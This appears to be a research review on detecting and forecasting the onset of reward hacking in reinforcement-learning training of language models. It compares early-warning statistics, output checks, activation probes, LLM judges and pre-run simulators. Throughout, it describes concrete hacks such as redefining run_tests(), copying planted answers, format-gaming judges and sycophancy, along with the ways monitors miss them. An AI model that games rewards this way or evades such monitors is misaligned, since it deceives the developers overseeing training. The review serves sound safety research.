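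Training on example answers also makes a gradual rise more likely, because it pushes up the probability of exploits at every step, whether or not the model ever samples one. Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only what the model tries. At 256 rollouts per step, an exploit with a probability of one in a million turns up about once in 3,900 steps. Until then, its probability can rise only as a side effect of rewarding other behavior, such as an easier hack or a habit of studying the grader. The main question EleutherAI's experiment leaves open is whether such side effects produce a steady rise.

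*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) provides the closest evidence from reinforcement learning, though it did not use importance sampling. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with other language models as judges. The judges wrongly accepted some worthless answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". Before training, the researchers multiplied the rate at which the model produced each such answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where an exploit took hold, the first exploit to do so was the one with the highest product.

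Rare exploits stayed rare in these experiments. Of 174,760 answers from the original model, only 19 matched any of the 14 known patterns, and no exploit took hold within 300 steps unless the researchers had first fine-tuned the model to use the patterns. Every exploit that did take hold in the main runs started with an expected 1.92 or more rewarded answers per step. For an exploit with a probability of one in a million, the expected number would be at most 0.00026. This threshold does not apply to every setup, since the LeetCode model in *Steering RL Training* began well below it.

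Both kinds of exploit were common enough to find by counting. Lyu and colleagues identified every pattern that could win from only 4,000 samples per starting model, and 4,000 samples from the LeetCode model would contain three or four hacks or attempts. Importance sampling would be more useful for exploits too rare to find this way, which might still emerge in runs with many millions of rollouts. Even an exact probability would not be enough to predict when hacking will take over, because Deng and colleagues found that a model with a higher initial hack rate can take substantially longer to reach onset.

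## The case that hacking is an abrupt transition with general warning signs

PRIME scores and importance sampling both require researchers to know in advance what the exploits look like. A third proposal treats the start of hacking as a sudden change, like the collapse of a fishery, and looks for warning signs that many such changes are supposed to share. If it works, a developer could get a warning without knowing which exploit is coming.

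### Abrupt shifts between agents

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on flawed proxy rewards in simulated environments such as traffic control. They varied the agents' capability by changing network size, how finely they could choose their actions, the noise in their observations and training length. More capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward, and in some cases the true reward dropped sharply at a threshold. In one traffic task, where the proxy was the cars' average speed, larger networks learned to stop a car on the entry ramp so that no others could merge and slow the highway traffic.

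Pan and colleagues proposed an anomaly-detection task called Polynomaly to encourage work on catching such shifts. A detector receives a trusted agent and an unknown one, and must classify the unknown one as misbehaving or not. Their baseline detectors measured how differently the two agents choose actions. No detector did best in every environment, and some did little better than chance.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, reused several of these environments and found that differences in how often each agent visits each situation predicted hacking much more accurately than differences in actions. In their example, one sharp turn on a cliff road barely changes a car's overall mix of actions but puts it somewhere the safe driver never goes. They use the measure mainly to prevent hacking, by penalising an agent that strays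 from a safe one. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a later version, in which the penalty is larger when the proxy correlates less with the true reward.

None of this provides a lead time. Polynomaly is used to assess an agent's current state, and Pan and colleagues' thresholds come from comparing agents of different capability. A sharp difference between a small network and a large one doesn't show that either changed suddenly during training.

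Evidence from single training runs is mixed on whether onset is abrupt. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) covers six studies of emergent misalignment, where training on something narrow, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. Three of the six describe the onset as abrupt. However, hacking rose slowly in EleutherAI's Qwen models, which suggests that onset isn't always abrupt.

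### Why a system slows down before it tips

The proposed warning signs come from ecology. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes how a lake or a fishery can become less stable for years while looking much the same. A healthy system recovers quickly from a small disturbance such as a hot summer. As it nears a tipping point, it recovers more and more slowly, which ecologists call *critical slowing down*.

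A simple model shows what this does to measurements. Let x(t) be the system's distance from its resting state at time t:

x(t+1) = φ x(t) + noise

The number φ, between 0 and 1, is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. It is also the correlation between each measurement and the next, called the lag-one autocorrelation. If the noise has variance σ² and is independent of x(t), then the variance V of x must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², which gives

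V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

Both quantities rise as recovery slows:

| φ | Share of a disturbance left after 10 steps | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 1.3 σ² |
| 0.7 | 3% | 2.0 σ² |
| 0.9 | 35% | 5.3 σ² |
| 0.99 | 90% | 50 σ² |

The theory's standard tipping point, a saddle-node bifurcation, shows why φ approaches 1. Near this point the system follows dx/dt = r − x², approximately, where x is now the system's position and r is a condition that slowly worsens. The system rests at x = √r, and small disturbances shrink at the rate 2√r, so φ = e^(−2√r) for measurements one time unit apart. As r falls to zero, φ rises to 1. Once r is negative, the nearby resting state no longer exists, and the system moves to a distant one.

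Neural networks can slow down near critical points too. *The RL Perceptron* (2023) found this in a solvable model of reinforcement learning, where training took longer to converge the closer a penalty was set to a critical value. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) found that a simple classifier can linger near an almost-stable solution before it generalises. In both cases the slowdown depends on how close a fixed setting is to its critical value, but it could only serve as an alarm if it grew within a single run.

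### An alarm at 0.7

*Reward Hacking Is a Phase Transition and We Can See It Coming* (Chauhan, 2025) applied the theory to reward hacking. The method takes the hack rate at each of five difficulty levels, removes the trend, and computes the autocorrelation in a sliding window. It raises an alarm when the autocorrelation exceeds 0.7.

Chauhan compared four ways of rewarding a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Outcome supervision scores only the final answer, process supervision scores each step of the reasoning, hybrid supervision mixes the two, and adaptive supervision relies more on step scores for harder problems. With five difficulty levels each, the four methods give 20 series. The counts below follow from Chauhan's onset times and recall figures.

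| Supervision | Series with hacking | Caught in advance | Average lead, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 3 | 1 | 700 |
| Process | 1 | 1 | 2,600 |
| Hybrid | 3 | 3 | 1,833 |
| Adaptive | 1 | 1 | 2,800 |

The alarm never fired in the 12 series without hacking, so its precision (the share of alarms that were correct) was 1.00. Under outcome supervision, its recall (the share of onsets it caught) was only 0.33. It caught the onset at the second-highest difficulty but missed two others, including the one on the hardest problems, where hacking began earliest, at step 1,100, and reached 50.6%. The 700-step average leaves out both misses.

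Chauhan doesn't say whether these series came from real training or simulation, or how many seeds they used. The one run in this comparison that Chauhan labels as real lasted 50 steps and used one seed, while the onset times extend to step 8,000. The five difficulty levels may also come from the same run, in which case there would be only four independent runs. These results are therefore a reason to try the method, but they can't establish its false-alarm rate.

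The method also needs a way to recognise hacks in order to compute a hack rate, and the main attraction of a general signal is that it doesn't need one. Autocorrelation is high in any series that rises smoothly, so if the detrending is imperfect, the alarm may only detect that hacking has begun to increase. Comparing the method with a plain threshold on the hack rate would show whether the autocorrelation adds anything. Whether the autocorrelation exceeds 0.7 also depends on how often the developer measures. In a stable process with φ = 0.97 per training step, the autocorrelation between successive measurements is 0.97 if the developer measures at every step, but 0.54 if they measure every 20 steps.

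### What ecologists found when they counted false alarms

Ecologists had tested such signals mostly on systems already known to be approaching a transition, which left the false-alarm rate unknown. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) estimated that rate with ROC curves for a simulated population, an experiment on water fleas and an ice-core record of a past glaciation. Boettiger and Hastings fitted two models to each, one of a stable system and one of a system nearing a tipping point, and simulated 500 histories from each model. They then compared the trend in variance with a likelihood method, which measures how much better the second model fits a history than the first.

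| Data | Crashes caught by variance, at 5% false alarms | Crashes caught by likelihood, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, when catching 90% | False alarms from likelihood, when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| Water fleas | 5.0% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

An alarm that fired at random would also catch 5% of crashes at a 5% false-alarm rate, so rising variance was almost useless on two of the three data sets. Autocorrelation was no more dependable, since it rose strongly by chance in one simulation of a stable system. These conditions were favourable because the likelihood comparison used histories simulated from models that match the theory. The perfect score on the ice core means that the two fitted models are easy to tell apart with 121 data points, but it doesn't prove that the real climate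 was nearing a tipping point of this kind.

Their other objection concerns which histories researchers choose to study. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that dies out if it falls below a certain size. They held conditions constant, so nothing pushed the population towards a tipping point. Of 1,000 simulated populations, 266 still collapsed by chance, and in many of them variance and autocorrelation had risen beforehand. A population escapes a stable state by chance through a quick run of losses, which raises both measures. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would conclude that the signals had worked.

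The ecologist John Drake replied in 2013 that this pattern might make even chance collapses predictable. Boettiger and Hastings answered in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), showing that the pattern precedes any large fluctuation, even in a system with only one stable state and therefore no other state to tip into. The warning would also be short, because a chance escape, though rare, happens fast.

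Experience with training runs can mislead in the same way. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, most failed runs show signs such as falling entropy and a jump in divergence from the original model 30 to 100 steps before the reward visibly breaks. But we can't learn from failed runs alone how often the same signs appear in successful ones. This description also fits hacking runs poorly, because their proxy reward may keep rising.

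*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) has a similar gap. It studied *grokking*, where a network suddenly generalises long after memorising its training data, and tracked a geometric signal in 13 runs on a language task. The signal rose before the transition in 11 of the 12 runs that grokked, sometimes very early. Only one run did not grok, which is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

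Researchers can avoid the selection problem by repeating an experiment and keeping every run, as Boettiger and Hastings point out. Repetition is much easier with small language models than with lakes. But repetition cannot help if the signal is wrong for the system. *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning* (Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos, 2013) found that simple ecological models can collapse without the usual signals. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) described systems where variance and autocorrelation fall before a shift. *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis* (Jäger and Füllsack, 2019) identified classes of systems that always give the signals but never have a critical transition.

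Defenders can point to financial markets, where *Lack of Critical Slowing Down* found rising variability before every known crash. The signal also gave seven false alarms, and the crashes showed no critical slowing down, so it may have worked for some other reason. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* recommends combining several indicators with knowledge of the system, and treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. In RL training, that could mean pausing a run to read some rollouts.

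### Does a training run meet the theory's conditions?

Critical slowing down requires a system that is at rest in a stable state. An honest model may never be in one. If an exploit earns more than honest attempts from the start, its share p can grow from the first step at a constant rate s:

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

With s = 0.1 per step, p takes about 46 steps to rise from 0.01% to 1%, and another 46 to reach 50%. In samples of 256 rollouts, the rise is barely visible over the first 46 steps and then looks sudden, although s is constant. No stable state has disappeared, so the theory predicts no warning. The LeetCode model in *Steering RL Training* fits this pattern, since steady growth of 7 or 8% per step would be enough to take its hacking rate from 0.09% to the point where hacks outnumbered correct solutions.

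A real tipping point is still possible. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides answers into correct ones, hacks and rejected ones, and derives the condition under which training on the proxy starts to reduce correctness. The condition depends on the model's current behavior, so it can become true partway through a run. Wu and Tang found a plausible cause, which is too little reward from honest solutions. When they limited how many correct rollouts could influence each update, their models returned to hacking sooner, and the lower the limit, the sooner they returned. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving honestly and never returned to hacking.

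Ecologists also assume that conditions worsen slowly enough for the system to settle many times along the way. In Wu and Tang's original runs, the honest phase lasted only about 15 steps, which is hardly enough time for the model to settle, let alone for a sliding window to show a trend.

Hacking could also start by chance, without any gradual change. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) attributes grokking to random training noise that eventually pushes a network out of a temporarily stable state. If Boettiger and Hastings are right, such an escape gives no useful warning. The noise-driven theory implies that larger batches should delay the transition exponentially, because they reduce the noise. But Deng and colleagues found that more rollouts per prompt made hacking start sooner. This is evidence against noise-driven escape as the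 explanation for hacking, but it is not decisive, because more rollouts also give the model more chances to find the exploit.

Finally, the estimates need many precise measurements. If the true autocorrelation φ is 0.5 and the window is 40 steps, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.14, so a value above 0.7 is not unusual. In a run where hacking takes over by step 100, a developer can't make the window much longer. Chauhan's series are long enough, but they don't come from real runs.

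Sampling noise makes the problem worse. Suppose the true hack rate hovers around 5%, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point and an autocorrelation φ of 0.9. Estimating it from 256 rollouts adds an independent error of about 1.4 percentage points at each step, which lowers the measured autocorrelation to about 0.11. Boettiger (2012) notes a similar finding in ecology, where ordinary levels of noise can hide an expected signal. Variance, by contrast, can give a false warning. The sampling variance of a hack rate p measured from n rollouts is p(1 − p)/n, which grows almost fivefold as p rises from 1% to 5%, whether or not the model is becoming less stable.

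A developer could train a classifier to find warning signs without a theory of what they look like. In *When RLHF Fails*, Abahana (2026) trained small models against a learned reward and compared their answers to the same prompts at successive checkpoints. An answer counted as a hack if its proxy reward had risen since the previous checkpoint while a judge model's score had fallen. A classifier given only earlier measurements, including both scores, divergence and repetition, predicted these hacks with an AUC of 0.82. It caught 79% of them, but five of every six alarms were false, partly because only 6.6% of the cases were hacks. The test cases also came from the same runs and prompts as the training cases. Some of the success may be regression to the mean. An answer with an unusually low proxy reward and an unusually high judge score tends to be followed by one with a higher reward and a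 lower judge score, which counts as a hack even if the model hasn't changed.

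## The case that checking outputs works as well as any precursor

Many reward hacks leave evidence in the answer. The LeetCode model in *Steering RL Training* had to define a function called run_tests() to cheat, so a text search for that definition would find its attempts. On this view, a signal from a model's activations, or from questioning its checkpoints, is worth having only if it gives an earlier warning than a text search would.

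An output check can be an exact rule, like this search, or a stricter grader, such as EleutherAI's secure one. Where no program can tell a hack from honest work, a second language model can judge the answer. A developer can turn any of these checks into an alarm for a training run by counting the flagged rollouts at each step and setting a threshold for that count.

Such a count can give a long lead because researchers usually place onset at a hack rate of 25% or 50%. Suppose the log-odds of an exploit's share grow by 0.1 per step. An exact check that fires at three hacks in a batch of 256 will usually fire before the hack rate reaches 1%, and the rate then takes 35 steps to reach 25%. This lead is nearly as long as the one Beigi and colleagues report for their joint score.

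### A hack that a string comparison catches

A July 2026 post on the forum LessWrong compared a probe with simple output checks. The author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model, to evaluate arithmetic expressions from left to right. Because of a planted flaw, the checker accepted both the correct answer and the result of treating every minus sign as a plus, so for 25 − 12 − 18 it accepted 55 as well as −5. The model learned to copy a number from its prompt.

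The model never found this flaw by itself. The author therefore printed the wrong number in the prompt as the answer from "a previous attempt", showed the model an example that copied it, and lengthened the expressions to eight terms so that the model often got them wrong when it did the arithmetic. Hacking then took over in about five steps, with the hack rate rising from 0 to 1 and true accuracy falling from 0.64 to 0.

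The author trained the probe on rollouts from the resulting model and compared it with simpler ways of separating hacked answers from honest ones.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Compare the answer with the number in the prompt | 1 |
| Probe, averaged over the whole answer | 0.998 |
| Probe, start of the answer only | 0.996 |
| Size of the answer | 0.98 |
| Model's own probability for its answer | 0.91 |
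| Probe, just before the answer begins | 0.565 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels | 0.54 |

The 0.996 is weak evidence of early warning because a hacked answer was only a few characters long and its start already contained the copied number. Before the model wrote anything, the probe did barely better than one trained on shuffled labels.

The author then tried to produce a hack that a string comparison would not detect so easily. The checker now required at least four equals signs, so a model that copied the number would also have to invent working that led to it. The model never learned to do this. The hack rate reached 6% once and then fell, while true accuracy rose from 0.78 to 0.91. The author concludes that in this setup a hack was either obvious from the output or too far from the model's usual behaviour for training to reinforce.

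The experiment used a single seed and gave a precursor little chance to succeed. Hacking took over in five steps, and the author trained the probe afterwards, so nobody tested whether the activations changed before the hack rate did. The post also doesn't give the number of honest rollouts in the comparison. If the model was already hacking almost every time, there may have been few, which would make the 0.565 imprecise.

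The string comparison had an advantage too, since the author knew which number the model would copy. The post's reply is that a developer can always recompute the true answer on a verifiable task. But a developer who can do that easily would normally use the true answer as the reward. The reply is stronger when the stricter check is too slow to run on every rollout but practical to run on a sample.

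### What "early" means for an activation monitor

*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* found early signs of hacking in models from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, which were fine-tuned on data containing 0, 5, 10, 50, 90 or 100% reward hacks. The researchers trained a classifier on activations from the 0% and 100% models, then applied it to the models in between. The classifier's score rose with the share of reward hacks in the data, most steadily in Llama and Falcon.

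These signs could give early warning only within a single answer, and their timing differed between model families. In Llama, the score was high near the start of the reasoning and then declined. In Qwen, it rose towards the end, and in Falcon the pattern depended on how much hacking data the model had seen. An early score could let a developer stop an agent before it acts. But the researchers measured only models that had finished fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their results whether the score would rise before the hack rate during training.

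The experiment also cannot show that activations reveal hacks that a reader of the output would miss. GPT-4o produced the reference labels by reading the finished answers, so any disagreement with these labels counted as an error by the monitor. For models with some hacking data, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. The classifier had also learned to tell which of two models produced an activation, not which answers contained hacks. A high score on the first few words may therefore mean only that it recognised the model.

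Probes may also depend on the same text that an output check would read. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tested probes for sycophancy, bias and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Removing the text that revealed the behaviour lowered their AUC by 8 to 38 points. None of these tests involved reward hacking during training, but the results are a reason to compare every probe with a reader of the same text.

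### Where reading the answer is harder

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) make this comparison in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, using language-model judges that read the answers and probes that read Qwen3-4B's activations. They test three environments. The first has the run_tests() loophole. In the second, a medical chatbot earns partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. In the third, the reward for a biography gives so much weight to detail that the model invents facts.

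| Environment | AUC, probe trained on the same hack | AUC, probe trained on other data | AUC, judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Medical chat | 0.91 | 0.65 | 0.67–0.69 |
| Biography | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.64–0.66 |

The middle and bottom rows are the best evidence here against relying on output checks. Disguised hacks emerged in these environments, and the judges were poor at finding them, while probes trained on the same hack did much better. (The biography figures for the judges and the same-hack probe come from only 93 answers.) However, each of those probes was trained on three runs in which the model had already hacked. A developer facing a new exploit would have only probes trained on general examples of deception, sycophancy or hallucination, which did about as well as the judges. Probes may therefore outperform judges only when the same hack has occurred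 before.

Even a judge that reads the model's reasoning can miss a hack. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* that a model may exploit an accidental pattern in the training data without making this explicit in its reasoning.

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2026) look for such hacks by cutting the model's reasoning off at several points and making it answer immediately. A model that uses a shortcut can earn a high reward after only a small part of its reasoning. In mathematics, they report gains of more than 65% over a 72-billion-parameter monitor that read the reasoning, and in coding, more than 30% over a 32-billion-parameter one. The method needs several extra answers per rollout, and an easy problem might look like a shortcut. But it uses only answers and rewards, so a defender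 of output checks can count it as one.

### Changing the surface of an answer

When the reward comes from a judge model, a common hack is to write whatever the judge likes, such as headings and bullet points. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, detect this by editing the answer and scoring it again. They make five versions with a different format and the same meaning, and five that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. If J is the judge's score for an answer y, the two effects are:

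Δ_format = J(y) − average J(versions with a new format)

Δ_content = J(y) − average J(versions with new content)

The test flags the answer when the format accounts for more than about 60% of the total effect:

G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content) > 0.6

For one honest summary, the format effect was 0.08 and the content effect was 0.15, so G was about 0.35. For a gamed answer with many bullet points and repetitive content, the effects were 0.31 and −0.12. Human raters gave that answer 5.1 out of 10, while the judge gave it 8.2. Akter and colleagues describe G as a number between 0 and 1, but here it is about 1.6, because rewriting the content raised the judge's score. If the content effect had been −0.40, G would have been negative, and the test would have passed an answer whose score depended on its format.

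The full detector also checks whether the reasoning is valid and whether the judge still agrees with people. For the same 1,200 human-labelled examples, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% in the abstract, but 71.7% and 75.2% in the comparison with other methods. The lower pair is more believable as an overall result because the higher pair is the best of eight in their breakdown by task and judge. In that comparison, the detector's F1 score was 0.73, against 0.65 for a probe and 0.70 for a judge with a prompt designed to resist gaming. Combining that judge with the detector raised the score to 0.79.

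The stress test is much weaker on hacks that don't depend on format. By itself it caught 11 to 18% of confident hallucinations, sycophantic answers and invented citations, while the check on agreement with people caught 67 to 71% of them.

The early-warning claim is also based on that agreement check. With GPT-4 as the judge, the correlation between its scores and human ratings fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The alarm came at checkpoint 4, or at checkpoint 3 with a Llama judge. Akter and colleagues measure lead time up to the point where humans prefer the model's answers in fewer than half of comparisons, and report a median of three checkpoints.

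This is a warning of a visible decline in quality, which can come well after gaming begins. It also depends on human ratings, a gold measure that developers often lack during training. The published procedure uses the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms until the sixth, so a developer who followed it would not have received either alarm at the time reported in the paper.

### How reliable the judges are

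If a language model does the checking, its false alarms limit how early it can warn. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko et al., 2026) combined eleven public datasets into one benchmark and tested six inexpensive models as judges on about 5,000 answers and agent transcripts from six of the datasets. The judges' AUC ranged from 0.817 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.962 for Qwen 3.5 Flash. At the same threshold, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of honest answers and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%.

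A false-positive rate of 2.2% is high when hacks are rare. It produces between five and six false flags on average in a batch of 256 honest rollouts, while a hack rate of 1% adds only two or three real ones. If the judge catches 90% of hacks and its errors are independent, the hack rate must reach about 3% before the number of flags is three standard deviations above its usual level. With the steady growth assumed earlier, that leaves 24 steps before the hack rate reaches 25%, compared with 35 for the exact check. A judge that makes the same mistake on many similar rollouts would need a higher threshold, so its warning would come even later.

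A developer also can't assume that a false-alarm rate measured on one dataset will hold on another. The four strongest judges with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-use transcripts than on the other sources, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano, however, was more accurate on those transcripts. Quan and colleagues caution that the datasets also differ in length, task and labelling, so tool use may not be the cause.

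Training a judge on known hacks did not reliably solve this. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on five of the six sources at a time and tested it on the one left out. Its AUC rose by 0.24 on one held-out source and fell by 0.14 on another. Removing the written reasoning from the transcripts raised this small model's AUC from 0.78 to 0.85 before fine-tuning, but lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's from 0.977 to 0.950 on a smaller set.

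Detectors with similar AUCs can also perform differently at the threshold a developer would use. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compared a small encoder trained on records of agents' actions with a language-model judge that had the same information. Their AUCs were almost equal, at 0.947 and 0.951, but at a 5% false-positive rate the encoder caught 83% of hacks and the judge caught 71%. The encoder also cost roughly ten thousand times less per record.

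### The lead that a precursor adds

A fair test of a precursor would therefore run it and the best output check on the same training runs, with each threshold set to give the same false-alarm rate on clean runs. The quantity of interest is the difference between their lead times:

added lead = (onset − signal's alarm) − (onset − check's alarm) = check's alarm − signal's alarm

Suppose each alarm fires in one clean run out of twenty. If the precursor fires at step 60 of a hacking run and the output check fires at step 75, the precursor gives 15 more steps of warning. This difference doesn't depend on when hacking began, so it is the same whether a fixed rule or an AI agent reading the training logs dates the onset. The onset still determines whether either alarm came in time. Runs in which only one alarm fires have no difference to average, so they need to be reported separately.

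Both methods should also be built with the same knowledge. A string comparison written after someone has seen the hack has an unfair advantage over a precursor built without that knowledge. A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs should be compared with a check whose author has read those hacks.

Beigi and colleagues come closest to this test. Their joint score predicted later hacking even among checkpoints with similar hack rates, so it could give somewhat earlier warning than a simple count of hacks. But they don't report when that count would have triggered an alarm at the same false-alarm rate.

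## The case for forecasting onset before the run starts

An alarm during training comes after the developer has chosen a model, a set of tasks and a learning rate. Deng and colleagues argue that onset depends on these choices and on chance, so a forecast made before the run should be a probability distribution over onset steps. For instance, it could give a 20% chance of onset before step 80 and a 50% chance before step 120.

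### How often the starting model already hacks

The simplest forecast would use only the hack rate before training. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a way to test this with little compute. The company, which hosts reinforcement learning runs, had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct write stories about an ancient forest. Each run rewarded one word that the prompt never mentioned, and use of that word counted as the hack. Training lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

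| Secretly rewarded word | Stories using it before training | Steps until half of stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Above about 1%, halving the starting rate delayed onset by only about three steps. Below that, the delays were much longer and less regular. The starting rates are all multiples of 1/640, so the researchers probably measured them on 640 stories, and "Tuesday" probably appeared in just one. One more appearance would have doubled its measured rate.

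*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt Prime Intellect's conclusion that no level of rarity is safe and that rare hacks are merely slow to emerge. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing an exact film quotation. Qwen2-7B produced it 3.5% of the time at the start, made no progress for 40 steps, and then learned to produce it almost every time. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.48% to only 10%, and Qwen2-1.5B from 0.31% to 0.71%. The models also differ in size, so the starting rate may not be the only cause.

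The starting rate a model needs also varies with the task and the reward. On one competition mathematics problem, a model that started with a 3.9% success rate stalled near 10% when only the final answer counted, but reached 92% when a judge gave credit for intermediate steps. Partial credit may likewise have helped Beigi and colleagues' model learn to hack.

Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20% were hacks, and then trained them with reinforcement learning. All three models were slowest to start hacking after the 5% mix. In Llama-3.2-3B, every mix eventually led to a hack rate of about 80%, so the share of hacks mainly affected when hacking started.

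Comparisons between models are less reliable. In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues gave several models a larger set of examples, 1.2% of which were hacks. The models began reinforcement learning with hack rates near zero, but Qwen2.5-7B ended up hacking about 96% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B never learned to hack. In Deng and colleagues' coding experiments, a model with a higher initial hack rate could take substantially longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate.

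### Competition from honest answers

Training compares each hack's reward with the rewards of other rollouts on the same task, so it reinforces the hack if the others fail, but not if they solve the problem and earn the same reward. A model that often hacks problems it can already solve may therefore reach onset later than one that occasionally hacks problems it can't solve.

Wong and colleagues changed this competition by replacing some hard problems with easier ones in their coding environment with the run_tests() loophole, which raised the model's starting accuracy from 20% to 49%. With ten seeds for each mix, the share of runs that hacked fell from 100% to 60%, and onset came about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems apparently did more than postpone hacking.

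Prime Intellect found a similar effect by changing how it scored a writing task that had rules such as "do not use any commas". This time, the scoring secretly rewarded the word "silver".

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score | Steps until half of responses hacked |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | perfect from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | perfect from the start | 51 |
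| Average of all checks | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The hack spread fastest when the model could not improve on the visible task, either because the task was nearly impossible or because the score was already perfect. Each row gives a single step count, so small differences, such as 47 versus 51 steps, may be due to chance. The result for perfect scores also depends on the reward design, since the secret word earned extra reward on top of a perfect answer. Under a pass-or-fail grader, a hack can't earn more than a correct solution, so the reward doesn't favor hacks if the model already solves every problem.

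Even the wording of the prompt affected the timing. When the prompt banned writing about metals or metallic colors, "silver" spread at step 41 instead of step 64, perhaps because the ban itself made the model more likely to produce words about metals. A 3-billion-parameter model showed a smaller effect in the same direction.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* provides a formula that includes both the starting rate and the competition. Let p be the share of answers that the grader accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The log-odds of a hack among accepted answers, z = ln[q/(1 − q)], change at the rate

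dz/dt = p(1 − p)(L + qD)

D is never negative, and it measures how differently a change in the model's weights affects hacks and correct answers. L is positive if the changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones also favor hacks over correct answers, and negative if they favor correct answers over hacks. When L is negative, hacking grows only if q, the share of accepted answers that are hacks, exceeds −L/D. If L is −0.02 and D is 1, that threshold is 2%, so a model at 1% will hack less as training continues, while a model at 3% will hack more. L and D depend on the model and change during training, so no single starting rate is safe for every recipe.

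Something similar has worked on a much larger model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes forecasts for the training of Beam, which has 501 billion parameters. If π is the share of rollouts that show some behaviour and z is now the log-odds of that behaviour, the forecast is

dz/dt ≈ 2c g π(1 − π)

Here g is the reward advantage of the behaviour over the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations, and c is a learning constant. Reflection AI measured π and g before training, from a few dozen groups of rollouts, and fitted c to one completed run. The equation correctly predicted whether changes to the reward would increase or reduce unwanted habits such as needless formatting. A companion equation predicted reward gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.46 for a forecast based on the model's best results over repeated attempts.

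These results are good evidence that measurements before training can predict the direction in which a behaviour will change. Predicting the step at which it will change is harder. If we hold g constant and fit the equation to the 11 steps that "forgotten" took in Prime Intellect's experiment, it predicts about 218 steps for "copper", which took 45. This isn't a fair test of the method, because g would change as the word spread, but it shows how far off the predicted step can be even when the direction is right.

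### Simulating the run

Deng and colleagues built a simulator, SimHack, to predict the onset step. They collected 325 real runs covering 33 recipes, which differed in model size (Qwen3-0.6B or Qwen3-4B), task order, learning rate and the number of rollouts per task. In 305 runs, the model could overwrite run_tests(). In the other 20, the prompt showed example tests and the grader accepted any code that passed them, so the model could hard-code the expected outputs.

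For each task, SimHack stores the probabilities that a rollout will be correct, a hack or something else, which is mostly failed code, instead of simulating the billions of weights in a network. For the run_tests() tasks, Deng and colleagues estimated the starting probabilities from 1,024 rollouts per task before training. At each simulated step, SimHack takes the tasks that the recipe schedules and draws random outcomes from their probabilities. It then updates the probabilities of every task, including those outside the batch, because learning to hack one problem can make a real model more likely to hack others.

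In a simplified update with invented numbers, Task A gets 16 rollouts, of which 6 are correct, 2 are hacks and 8 fail. Successes of either kind earn 3.5 and failures earn 0.5, so the mean reward is 2, the standard deviation is 1.5, and each success scores +1 after normalization. SimHack averages over the eight successes, which gives correct answers a weight of 0.75 and hacks 0.25.

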